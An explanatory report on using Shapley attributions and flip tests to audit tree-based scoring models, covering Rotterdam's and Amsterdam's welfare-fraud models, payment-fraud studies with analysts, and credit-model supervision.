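In the Shapley calculation, a flip test on gender corresponds to gender becoming known last, after the other 314 inputs.

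An input's contribution when it becomes known last differs by a factor from the change in score when the input is flipped, because interventional contributions are measured against the average of the background data. If half the background cases are men, sex contributes half the flip difference to a woman's score when it becomes known last. Similarly, in the tender model, flipping the number of bidders changes the score by 3 for a tender with a steep price cut, but the number of bidders contributes only 1.5 when it becomes known last.

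The model has 315 inputs, and gender is equally likely to take any position in a random ordering of them. Its Shapley value therefore gives a weight of only 1/315 to the case where all other inputs are known, and mostly reflects cases where many are still unknown.

For a question about discrimination, the flip test is a more natural choice than interventional attribution. It changes only one input in a real person's record to test whether she would have had a different score as a man, whereas interventional attribution mixes the values of many people. But the flip test cannot divide a difference in score among several inputs that change together, as an illustration in the joint article shows.

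It begins with a typical 30-year-old man at position 16,815 on the list, where everyone above 27,000 is at risk of investigation. Turning him into a struggling single mother takes four steps:

| Change, in the article's order | Places moved up |
|---|---|
| Female | 4,542 |
| Two children | 2,134 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 |
| Total | 11,902 |

The total puts her at position 28,717. The positions are estimates, because Lighthouse simulated the 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city supplied. Making the changes in a different order could produce different figures. Averaging each change over all 24 possible orders would give its Shapley value, with the typical man as the single reference case.

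Nobody appears to have published Shapley values for the Rotterdam model, although Lighthouse put its materials online for others to test. In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Versluis (2025) trained new boosted models on the artificial data and compared the scores of 13 invented profiles, such as single mothers and migrant workers. Small changes to the inputs or to the weights of the training cases could alter the bias substantially. Without real labels, Versluis could not test whether the changes made the models more or less accurate.

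### Twenty inputs about language

About 20 of the 315 inputs concerned language, including ratings of how well someone spoke and wrote Dutch, whether the person had met the official language requirement, and how many appointments had dealt with it. Testing such inputs one at a time can give a badly wrong answer.

Two invented models use the same two inputs, each of which records whether a person's Dutch is poor. One adds 1 to the score if either input indicates poor Dutch, and the other adds 1 only if both do. The table compares a person whose inputs both indicate poor Dutch with a reference person whose inputs both indicate good Dutch.

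| | Either input is enough | Both inputs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the first input alone | 0 | 1 |
| Flip the second input alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip both together | 1 | 1 |

In the "either" model, flipping each input separately makes language appear to have no effect, because the other input still indicates poor Dutch. In the "both" model, it makes the effect of language look twice as large as it is. The Shapley values add up to the correct total in both models, but they do not show which rule the model follows. They also divide the total among the inputs, so if 20 interchangeable language inputs shared a total of 1, each would get 0.05 and could rank far below age, even if language as a whole mattered more.

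Both problems disappear if the auditor treats the language inputs as a group, either flipping them together or adding up their signed attributions for each person. Lighthouse got the ratio of 2.22 by changing all the proficiency inputs at once. The language requirement had the largest effect of any single language input, but flipping it alone gave a ratio of just over 1.5.

Grouping inputs also prevents impossible records. From the city's code and data, the reporters identified more than 130 rules linking inputs. For example, someone with two children has to be a parent, so the parenthood flag and the number of children must change together. The city had also split district of residence into nine yes-or-no columns, which the reporters changed together. An interventional Shapley calculation constantly produces records that break such rules unless the analyst treats each linked group as a single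 player. Even with groups, a flip can create an odd case, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

It is harder to decide which inputs belong in a group. Caseworkers often expected people who had not passed the language requirement to take a long time to find a job, and the model used that estimate as an input too. People with poor Dutch were also less likely to have comments on their attitude. If the auditor leaves these inputs unchanged, the flip test measures only how the model uses the recorded language skills. If the auditor changes them too, the test captures more of how poor Dutch affected someone's score, but it requires assuming how caseworkers would have assessed the same person with better Dutch.

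Another language input stored the person's native language as one of 265 numerical codes. A tree that compares these codes with a cut-off groups languages by where they happen to fall in the numbering. About half the people had the code 0, and the city did not know what that code meant. An auditor could therefore learn nothing from even an exact attribution for this input.

Ethnicity was not among the inputs, so it could not receive an interventional attribution or be flipped. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin. Language is an imperfect proxy, and the city pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy. The factor of 2.22 is therefore the effect of recorded Dutch proficiency, and the difference between ethnic groups could be smaller or larger. Measuring that difference would require data on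 recipients' origins, which Rotterdam declined to provide even as totals.

### What the investigators had recorded

The labels came from earlier investigations, for which the city had selected people in different ways. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 offences. It investigates 1,000 women after tips that are right 60% of the time and finds 600. A model trained on these records would predict three times as much risk for women as for men. The attribution for gender would describe the model correctly, even though men and women broke the rules equally often.

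Lighthouse gives a similar example without numbers, and says it does not know which groups such effects distorted in Rotterdam. The training data as a whole appear to have been unusual, since about half the people in them had broken the rules, compared with 21% of a random sample of recipients.

The city retrained the model every year on the latest investigations, some of which the previous model had prompted. In the opinion *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee for the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit warns that this can create a feedback loop in which an over-represented group gets ever higher scores. Investigating a group more often need not raise its scores, because the model learns from the share of offenders among those investigated, which could stay the same. That share will rise if investigators search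 harder in that group or open only its most suspicious files. The committee recommends continuing random checks, which would reveal such a distortion.

The labels also combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. Many violations came from a rule that recipients must promptly report small changes in their circumstances, and many recipients did not understand the procedure. Poor Dutch plausibly predicts mistakes on a form, but it is much weaker evidence of an intention to cheat. An auditor who had written down beforehand how fraud should appear in the data would have to reject the language inputs, while one looking for errors might accept them.

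El Aazani and colleagues also hold that the purpose of the check determines which inputs are acceptable. They would allow more if the city were offering help with paperwork. Assuming strict checks, they accepted age and missed appointments but rejected gender, postcode, literacy, number of children and assertiveness.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 violations instead of 210, and 685 people would still have been investigated with no violation found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the ROC curve for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the 50% is right, but the curve was close to the diagonal that represents chance. Attributions could not have revealed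 this poor performance, because they add up exactly to the score however accurate the model is.

### Amsterdam's readable model

El Aazani and colleagues also concluded that a city cannot meaningfully explain a boosted model to residents. In their view, the city could say only how many trees had selected someone because of age and how many because of housing. This overlooks attributions, which combine all the trees into one number per input. Amsterdam gave its staff such numbers for a random forest that flagged possible illegal holiday rentals, according to the Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. Still, attributions do not provide the plain rule the committee wanted, such as "you were selected because your age is between A and B".

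For welfare applications, Amsterdam chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model developed at Microsoft Research. It is also a boosted model, but each tree uses only one input, apart from optional terms for selected pairs. All the steps for one input therefore add up to a single curve, and the raw score is a sum:

raw score = constant + curve 1 (input 1) + curve 2 (input 2) + … + curve 15 (input 15)

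Without pair terms, a model's raw score is a sum of one curve per input, so anyone can look up what a given value of an input contributes. Tree 2 of the tender model has this form because it uses only the repeat-winner input. Tree 1 needs a pair term because the effect of the price cut depends on the number of bidders. When there are no pair terms, changing an input from one value to another changes everyone's raw score by the same amount, the difference between two points on that input's curve. Interventional and path-dependent attribution also agree if the training data are used as the background, since both give the height of the curve minus its average.

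This readability may reduce performance only slightly. On a standard data set for predicting income, Microsoft Research reports an AUROC of 0.928 for a readable model and 0.927 for XGBoost. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) found that such readable models predicted long-term unemployment in Switzerland nearly as well as the best black-box models.

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was meant to select new applications for closer examination. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

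The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results by group:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted the share in the second row to be equal across groups, so that each would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship by that measure, but it was biased against Dutch citizens by the measure in the third row, because a larger share of their flags was wrong. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input.

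Developers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the rest. When they retested on the earlier applications, the new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In a live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than others. The model also led to more investigations than caseworkers had, without finding a clearly higher share of applications that deserved one. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about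 7%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. If half the applicants were men and half were women, and 10% of the men were wrongly flagged, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model's underlying error rates for the two groups were equal.

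Amsterdam stopped the project in November 2023 and went back to relying on caseworkers. According to the city's analysis, they had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check still includes the earlier finding that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The 15 curves showed exactly how each input affected the score, but not which applicants had which values. The city could have looked for a proxy by dividing the gap in average scores between Dutch and other applicants among the inputs. It would still have had to rely on its investigators' verdicts to determine who had been wrongly flagged, and it admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

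## Payment fraud models and the analysts who review their alerts

Banks and online shops also score payments with tree-based models, and analysts review payments that look suspicious. Some systems chart the attributions next to the score. Attributions for a boosted model can be very stable, but experiments have not found that they help people judge alerts more accurately. Simulated payments also show that a stable attribution can rest on bad evidence.

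### Accounts that balanced too well

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) trained an XGBoost model on PaySim, a simulated record of 6.36 million mobile-money transactions over 743 hours. The simulator imitates the overall patterns of a real service. Of the transactions, 8,213 (0.13%) are fraudulent.

Because fraud is rare, Sharma measured performance by average precision, which is the precision at each fraud in the ranking, averaged over all the frauds. In the earlier example of ten tenders, the rigged ones came first, second and fifth, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87. A random order of the PaySim transactions would score about 0.001.

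The model scored 0.998 when its inputs included the sender's balances. Sharma found that the change in the sender's balance matched the transaction amount to within one currency unit in 99.45% of fraudulent transactions, but in only 21.3% of legitimate ones. This pattern probably comes from the simulator's bookkeeping, since there is no obvious reason why balances should match transaction amounts more often when a payment is fraudulent.

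Even without the input that measured the mismatch, the trees could reconstruct it from the amount and the sender's balances before and after the payment. Sharma therefore removed both balances as well as that input, and the average precision was then 0.768.

An auditor could easily miss this fault in a model that still had the two balances. Its attributions would probably go to the amount and the balances, each of which looks like reasonable evidence of fraud. A ranking of single inputs does not show the relationship between them, which is the source of the problem. In this case, the model's suspiciously good performance was a clearer warning than such a ranking would have been.

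The correction may also have removed some good evidence. Without the sender's balances, the model cannot detect whether a payment emptied the account, which a bank might want to know if it suspects a thief has taken over the account.

### What the network inputs added

Sharma then added 69 inputs that describe the network of accounts. Five are counts and flags: how often the sender's and the recipient's accounts appear in the data (their degree), whether each appears more than once, and how many distinct senders have paid the recipient. The other 64 come from node2vec, a method that describes each account with 32 numbers, which are similar for accounts with similar surroundings in the network.

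The network inputs did not improve average precision, which was 0.761 with them and 0.768 without them. The difference could be due to chance because Sharma used a single split of the data. Among the 103,165 test transactions that the first model had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, average precision rose from 0.006 to 0.009. Only 184 of these transactions were fraudulent, and both precision values are too low to be of much use to an analyst.

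The attributions for 2,000 random test transactions gave this ranking among the 79 inputs:

| Network input | Rank | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct senders to the recipient | 9 | 0.40 |
| Recipient's degree | 11 | not given |
| Best of the 64 node2vec numbers | 12 or lower | 0.013 |
| Sender's degree and both flags | – | 0 |

An attribution of 0.40 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.5, so the number of distinct senders clearly moves the scores. Since the model ranks payments no better than before, this input may move scores without improving them. The first two inputs in the table also contain nearly the same information, because most senders appear only once, so an auditor should treat them as a group.

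Sharma explains the zeros in a similar way. If nearly every sender appears once, the sender's degree hardly varies and the trees have nothing to split on. The flag for repeated recipients is probably useless because a tree can make the same split using the recipient's degree.

A random sample of 2,000 transactions contains only two or three frauds on average, so an auditor would need a separate ranking for the payments with high scores.

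Sharma also calculated the network inputs from all the transactions before splitting them into training and test sets. A payment in the first hour can therefore have a sender count that includes people who paid the same account weeks later. A bank would not have this information when the payment arrived. Sharma acknowledges the problem and recommends a test on real data kept in chronological order.

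### Planted fraud

Simulated data are useful because researchers know the true label of every payment and can plant a pattern to see whether a model finds it. Sharma added 40 fraud rings to PaySim, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers, and 39 of these transfers were in the test set. The model with network inputs caught all 39, while the model without them caught 30. On PaySim's original frauds, the model with network inputs had slightly lower recall (88.4% versus 89.2%).

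This shows that network inputs can help when fraud involves several connected accounts. But transfers from the same ring could appear in both the training and the test data, so the experiment does not show that the model would detect a new ring.

Researchers can test explanations in the same way. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) compared explanations from graph-based detectors with known laundering patterns in the data. It measured overlap as the number of items in both the explanation and the pattern, divided by the number in either, and used random selections as a baseline. Its breakdown by laundering type uses only five transactions per type. A similar test on Sharma's rings would check whether the attributions for the 39 transfers favour the network inputs.

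Such a test can show that an explanation method finds a pattern when it exists, but not that real criminals behave that way. For example, the sender's degree has an attribution of zero because PaySim's senders rarely pay twice. Real customers make many payments, so the same input could be useful to a bank.

### Stability and faithfulness

When the data contain no planted patterns, researchers usually test an explanation's stability and faithfulness instead. An explanation is stable if repeating the calculation on other cases gives a similar ranking of inputs, and faithful if the top-ranked inputs affect the model's output.

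Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, tested both on 590,540 real online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. To measure stability, they ranked the inputs in each of 30 random samples of 200 test transactions and calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings.

Suppose the tender model's inputs are ranked in three samples. In two of them, C is first, B second and R third, and in the other, B and R are swapped. The ranks add up to 3 for C, 7 for B and 8 for R, an average of 6. The squared distances from that average are 9, 1 and 4, a total of 14. If all three rankings had agreed, the ranks would have added up to 3, 6 and 9, and the squared distances would have totaled 18. W is the ratio of the two totals, 14/18, or 0.78. Perfect agreement gives 1, while 30 unrelated rankings would give about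 0.03 on average.

W was 0.99 for XGBoost and 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. Some of the gap probably comes from the explanation algorithms, because TreeSHAP is exact and the neural network's attributions are approximations. When Uddin and Aziz applied a second approximation to the same network, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.49.

The XGBoost result is reassuring for anyone who must document a fixed model. It does not show that the ranking would hold after retraining, because only the sample of cases changed. The model also had more than 400 inputs, and any that its trees never used would get a Shapley value of zero in every sample, which may have raised the agreement between samples.

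Stability also doesn't establish that the evidence is plausible. In the same study, a graph neural network had a W of 1.00, but the "inputs" in its ranking were 64 internal numbers with no direct meaning to an investigator. The balance shortcut in PaySim would probably be stable too, because almost every fraud shows it and a model that relied on it would do so in nearly any sample.

To test faithfulness, Uddin and Aziz masked the inputs with the largest attributions and measured how far the AUROC fell. In a second test, they kept those inputs and masked all the others.

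| XGBoost, number of top inputs | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC when they are masked | 0.193 | 0.260 | 0.288 |
| AUROC when only they are kept | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.511 |

The first row supports the attributions, because masking 15 of the more than 400 inputs removes most of the model's advantage over chance (its AUROC without masking was 0.870). The second row appears to contradict this, since the same 15 inputs are almost useless by themselves. Uddin and Aziz call XGBoost's attributions highly faithful and criticise the LSTM for scoring near chance with five inputs, although the LSTM's 0.495 was practically the same as XGBoost's 0.500. They also report an LSTM figure slightly below zero, which is impossible for an AUROC.

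The test itself may have caused the poor result in the second row. Masking 400 inputs produces transactions unlike any in the training data, and many trees will then send every case down the same branch. Retraining the model on the selected inputs would avoid this but would test a different model.

Even if attributions clearly passed a test of faithfulness, an auditor would still not know whether the model relied on sound evidence. In the PaySim simulation, the model depended heavily on the sender's balances. An attribution that ranked them highest would have described the model faithfully, even though the balances predicted fraud only because of a quirk of the simulation.

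### Analysts deciding one alert

An analyst decides whether one payment is fraudulent, while an auditor decides whether the whole model relies on acceptable evidence. Most experiments with human readers have tested the analyst's task. Attributions can't easily help with that task, because they describe the model and add no new facts about the payment.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) began by testing SHAP with students on simplified tasks in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly classified people as high earners, seeing each case first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them, and a further statistical test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points.

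A second experiment with 57 participants, mostly graduate students, also found no significant difference, but the charts changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil in a set of school records, 2 of 20 participants without a chart mentioned absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a chart that gave absences a large attribution.

Students may not use explanation charts the way professional analysts do. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied three fraud analysts reviewing real transactions from an online retailer. All the transactions had mid-range fraud scores, because the retailer's system decided the clear cases automatically. The analysts were less accurate with the score than without it. Adding SHAP explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

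Half the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally saw. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the real fraud rate of 15%, and 500 transactions for each type of display. Analysts could now pass a case to a senior colleague. Two displays were placebos. One listed random inputs as the explanation, and the other listed irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

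| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| The same with TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| The same with random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| The same with irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

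In the later study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but TreeSHAP made them slower without improving their decisions. Placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

Approving every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, so Amarasinghe and colleagues preferred to measure the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value and a wrongly blocked customer as a loss of 0.8 times that value. The differences in this measure were not significant either.

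The slower decision times may partly reflect a ten-minute penalty that the researchers added for every case passed to a senior colleague. If the times in the table include this penalty, as the method implies, subtracting it leaves about 38 seconds with the score alone, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random inputs. Reading a chart would then have added about ten seconds, whether or not its content was real.

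These results come from only three people, who saw the displays in a fixed order and may have learned to ignore the charts by the time they reached the placebos. They got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, so they could not learn when to trust an explanation. They also saw only cases where the model's prediction was uncertain.

### Confidence without better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger and later study, tested whether a different kind of Shapley value would help more. It compared eight value functions, including interventional and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews. The 37 participants included professional fraud analysts, and the cases came from five data sets, one of them a private collection of real fraud data.

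None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. With interventional attributions, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times those without an explanation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.09, which is consistent with anything from a considerable loss of accuracy to a slight gain.

Confidence was easier to change. Conditional attributions multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, while interventional ones had little effect (1.11). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably warn that explanations may encourage people to rely too much on the model, but higher confidence doesn't always change what people do. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, analysts reported more confidence with some explanations but passed about as many cases to senior colleagues.

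Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found no positive relationship between standard measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness, and how clear or reassuring people found the explanations. A developer who chooses an explanation method by its faithfulness score therefore doesn't know whether it will help an analyst.

### A bank that turned the charts into text

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singaporean bank OCBC's boosted model for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The bank found that its analysts were slow to interpret attribution charts, so a language model now turns the ten largest attributions for each alert into a short text. Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302.

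The analysts said the texts made alerts easier to assess, but the bank introduced the texts together with a new model, so the 89% does not show that the texts improved decisions. The figure also depends on the analysts' own verdicts, so it would rise if persuasive texts led them to confirm more alerts, even if the bank caught no more mules. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate texts for 20 test cases, all confirmed mules, so the ratings do not show how convincing a text can be about an innocent customer. The language models sometimes overstated an attribution tenfold.

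Sharma tested a language model, Llama 3.3, as the investigator. It could look up the transaction, the score with its five largest attributions, the account network and similar past cases. On 60 cases, half of them fraudulent, it was right 39 times, while applying a threshold of 0.5 to the score was right 43 times. It overruled the score in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent explanation. Llama 3.3 is old by late-2026 standards, so newer models might do better.

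Even specialists can misread an attribution chart. Zhang and colleagues report that low transaction activity has negative attributions, which lower the predicted risk. They conclude from this that inactivity is a stronger sign of a mule account, the opposite of what negative attributions indicate.

The same chart can still help an auditor. Some of the model's labels came from police seizure orders, and its inputs include the number of police orders a customer has received. If that number includes the order that produced the label, the label has leaked into the inputs. None of the police inputs is among the 15 with the largest mean absolute attributions, which is mildly reassuring, although such a ranking can hide rare inputs. The customer's age ranks first, and older customers get higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be easier to recruit as mules, but they offer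 this explanation only after reporting the result.

### Data scientists judging a whole model

The study closest to an auditor's work is *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists an income-prediction model and charts of how it worked. Five saw SHAP charts of a boosted model, and the other six saw the curves of a readable model like Amsterdam's. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

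Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump, and only one noticed that a category of employer appeared under three different names. Some used the charts to explain away what they saw. One compared the SHAP chart for age with another test and concluded, "All's good!" On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

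Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw correct charts, and others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment. Only 1.9% could accurately say what the scores in the overall ranking meant.

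These results are a strong reason not to audit a model by handing someone a chart and asking whether it looks right. They don't show that the charts made people worse at finding faults, because every participant had charts of some kind. The participants also had no written account of what the model should rely on, and they spent less than an hour on the task, while few auditors would approve a model that quickly.

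A better test would give auditors several fraud models, some with a known fault such as PaySim's balance shortcut. All the auditors would first write down how fraud should affect each input, and then only half would see the attributions. Researchers could compare how many faulty models and how many sound ones each group rejected.

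## Credit models and what financial supervisors ask for

Lenders use boosted models to predict which borrowers will default, and financial supervisors have to judge whether a lender understands its model well enough to rely on it. Central bank researchers have tried Shapley values on real mortgages and tested them on artificial data where the researchers knew the right answer. Supervisors now mention attributions in papers and guidance, usually with a warning about their limits. They have not settled whether a lender may use a complex model if it supplies attributions, or should use a simpler one when the stakes are high.

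### Six million mortgages

In an early Bank of England trial, *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) fitted a gradient-boosting model to predict mortgage defaults and estimated how much each input contributed to its predictions. Two of the researchers, Jung and Bracke (2019), wrote on the Bank's staff blog that the data covered 6 million UK mortgages.

Quantitative Input Influence changes some of a loan's inputs, runs the model again and records how the output changes. It estimates Shapley values from many such changes, so it is a form of interventional attribution. Unlike TreeSHAP, it doesn't use the structure of the trees, so a supervisor could apply it to a model that a bank lets the supervisor run but not inspect, though the estimates would have some sampling error.

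Jung and Bracke distinguish five things that people may want to know:

1. why one borrower got a particular prediction;
2. what drives the model's predictions in general;
3. how the model differs from a simpler one;
4. what the relationship between an input and the prediction looks like;
5. how the model would behave under new conditions.

Shapley attributions explain individual predictions, and the researchers averaged thousands of them to explain the model as a whole. The age of the mortgage was the most important driver in both the boosted model and a simple linear one. The two models had similar drivers overall but differed on the importance of the interest rate. When the researchers plotted the interest rate against its influence, the linear model produced a straight line, while the boosted model produced scattered points that rose and fell.

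Bracke and colleagues also report that the explanations varied a lot between groups of loans, so they clustered the loans by explanation, much as Lundberg and colleagues did with patients. An average over the whole portfolio would have hidden those differences.

They note that key drivers such as the interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house agree with earlier research in economics. This is better than an explanation made up after the fact, because economists had reached those conclusions before anyone fitted the model. The age of the mortgage is harder to interpret, because a high place in the ranking is compatible with three explanations. A borrower with an old mortgage has had time to pay off much of it, but has also had more time to run into trouble. If the data show all the loans at the same date, the age of a mortgage also reveals the year the lender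 approved it, so the input could be a proxy for how careful lenders were that year.

No one can answer the fifth question from attributions for past loans. Jung and Bracke give the example of an interest rate of 10%, which is outside the range in their chart. A linear model extends its line to that rate, but trees cannot continue a trend, as with Rotterdam's youngest recipients. Bracke and colleagues ran simulations on data unlike the model's training data and concluded that notable uncertainties remained. Lenders soon had a practical reason to ask the question, because British mortgage rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023.

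### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true importance of each input in a real loan portfolio, so researchers can only judge whether the attributions look sensible, which is an easy test to pass. If a model has 30 inputs and an expert would accept 20 of them as reasonable signs of default, a method that picks five inputs at random will pick only acceptable ones 11% of the time. If a researcher instead built the data so that only five inputs mattered, a random pick would have a 1 in 142,506 chance of finding exactly those five.

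In their Banco de España working paper *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, Alonso and Carbó (2022) generated artificial loan applicants and decided how much each input would matter for default. They then trained XGBoost and a neural network to predict the defaults, ranked the inputs by SHAP and by permutation importance, and compared both rankings with the true one. They also compared the sizes of the importances, since a method could rank the inputs correctly but exaggerate the differences in their importance.

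SHAP was more accurate than permutation importance, particularly for XGBoost. But the accuracy of both varied considerably with the data and the model, so a good result on one artificial portfolio does not guarantee the same on another. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that the inputs in their data were only weakly correlated, which suits both methods. They expect practitioners to combine strongly correlated inputs into groups before explaining a model.

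In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) of the Bank of England tested what happens when nobody does that. They created two kinds of data set, each with 50,000 cases and 50 inputs, and made the outcome a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one kind and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They fitted four models, including gradient boosting, applied SHAP and three other methods, and repeated everything 500 times.

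They used Spearman's rho to measure agreement with the true ranking of the top ten inputs. Rho is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the most important of ten inputs falls to last place and the other nine each move up one, rho is 0.45. With independent inputs, all the methods scored close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three strongest inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and an input with little or no real effect took its place.

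Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attributions become unreliable guides to what drives a model. Their test doesn't quite show this, because it compares the attributions with what drives the outcome in the data. Suppose default depends on loan size, and the monthly repayment is almost perfectly correlated with loan size but has no effect of its own. A boosted model may still split mainly on the repayment. An attribution that ranks the repayment first would then describe the model correctly, even though the repayment doesn't cause default.

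For linear regression, one of their four models, ranking the inputs by SHAP gives nearly the same order as ranking them by fitted coefficient, provided the inputs are on the same scale. Where that order differs from the true one, the error comes from the regression's poor coefficient estimates, which SHAP reflects accurately.

The result is still a problem for a bank that wants to tell its supervisor what makes borrowers default. It is less of a problem for an auditor who wants to know which inputs an existing model uses. To test attributions for that purpose, a researcher has to know which inputs the model uses, for example by writing the scoring formula by hand. Cickovic and Serafino recommend explaining groups of related inputs together. They also recommend deliberately varying inputs to see how the output changes, which is the idea behind the flip test.

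### Plausible and intuitive

Some banks may use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital they must hold. European rules require those estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite a warning from two Dutch authorities that AI models might fail this requirement. Such a model can produce an unintuitive result that estimates the bank's exposure better than a traditional model does.

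The requirement resembles the third question in an audit, except that the bank does not have to give its explanation in advance. A supervisor would learn more by asking the bank to file the expected direction of each effect before it fits the model.

A developer can also build the expectation into the model. Many boosting programs can prevent the predicted risk from ever falling as debt rises. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention Spanish research that proposes constraining credit models during training to improve both their predictions and their interpretability. With such a constraint, a chart showing that more debt raises the predicted risk is no longer evidence for the expectation, because the constraint rules out the opposite result. The evidence would have to come from the model's performance. If the constraint makes predictions on new loans much worse, the expectation was probably wrong.

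The International Association of Insurance Supervisors set out its position in a July 2025 application paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. It wants insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially when these affect customers or solvency. It suggests that supervisors could permit a complex system if the insurer also uses a tool such as Shapley values, but that insurers could consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the tool has limitations. Since every such tool has limitations, a supervisor could use the paper to justify either permitting the complex system or favouring a simpler one.

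### What "40% impact" means

The insurance paper also gives an example SHAP explanation for a customer, which attributes a premium to driving history ("40% impact"), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The explanation is short and easy to read, but the percentages have no stated base. The table shows invented attributions for two customers, in pounds.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
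| Average premium | 600 | 600 |
| Driving history | +100 | −100 |
| Vehicle type | +75 | −75 |
| Location | −50 | +50 |
| Everything else | −25 | +25 |
| Premium | 700 | 500 |

If the insurer ignores the signs, each customer's attributions add up to £250, and driving history accounts for 40% of that. Both customers would receive the same sentence, although driving history raised one premium and lowered the other. The first customer might also conclude that location contributed to the high price, when it reduced the price by £50. If the insurer counted only the inputs that raised the first customer's premium, driving history would account for 57%.

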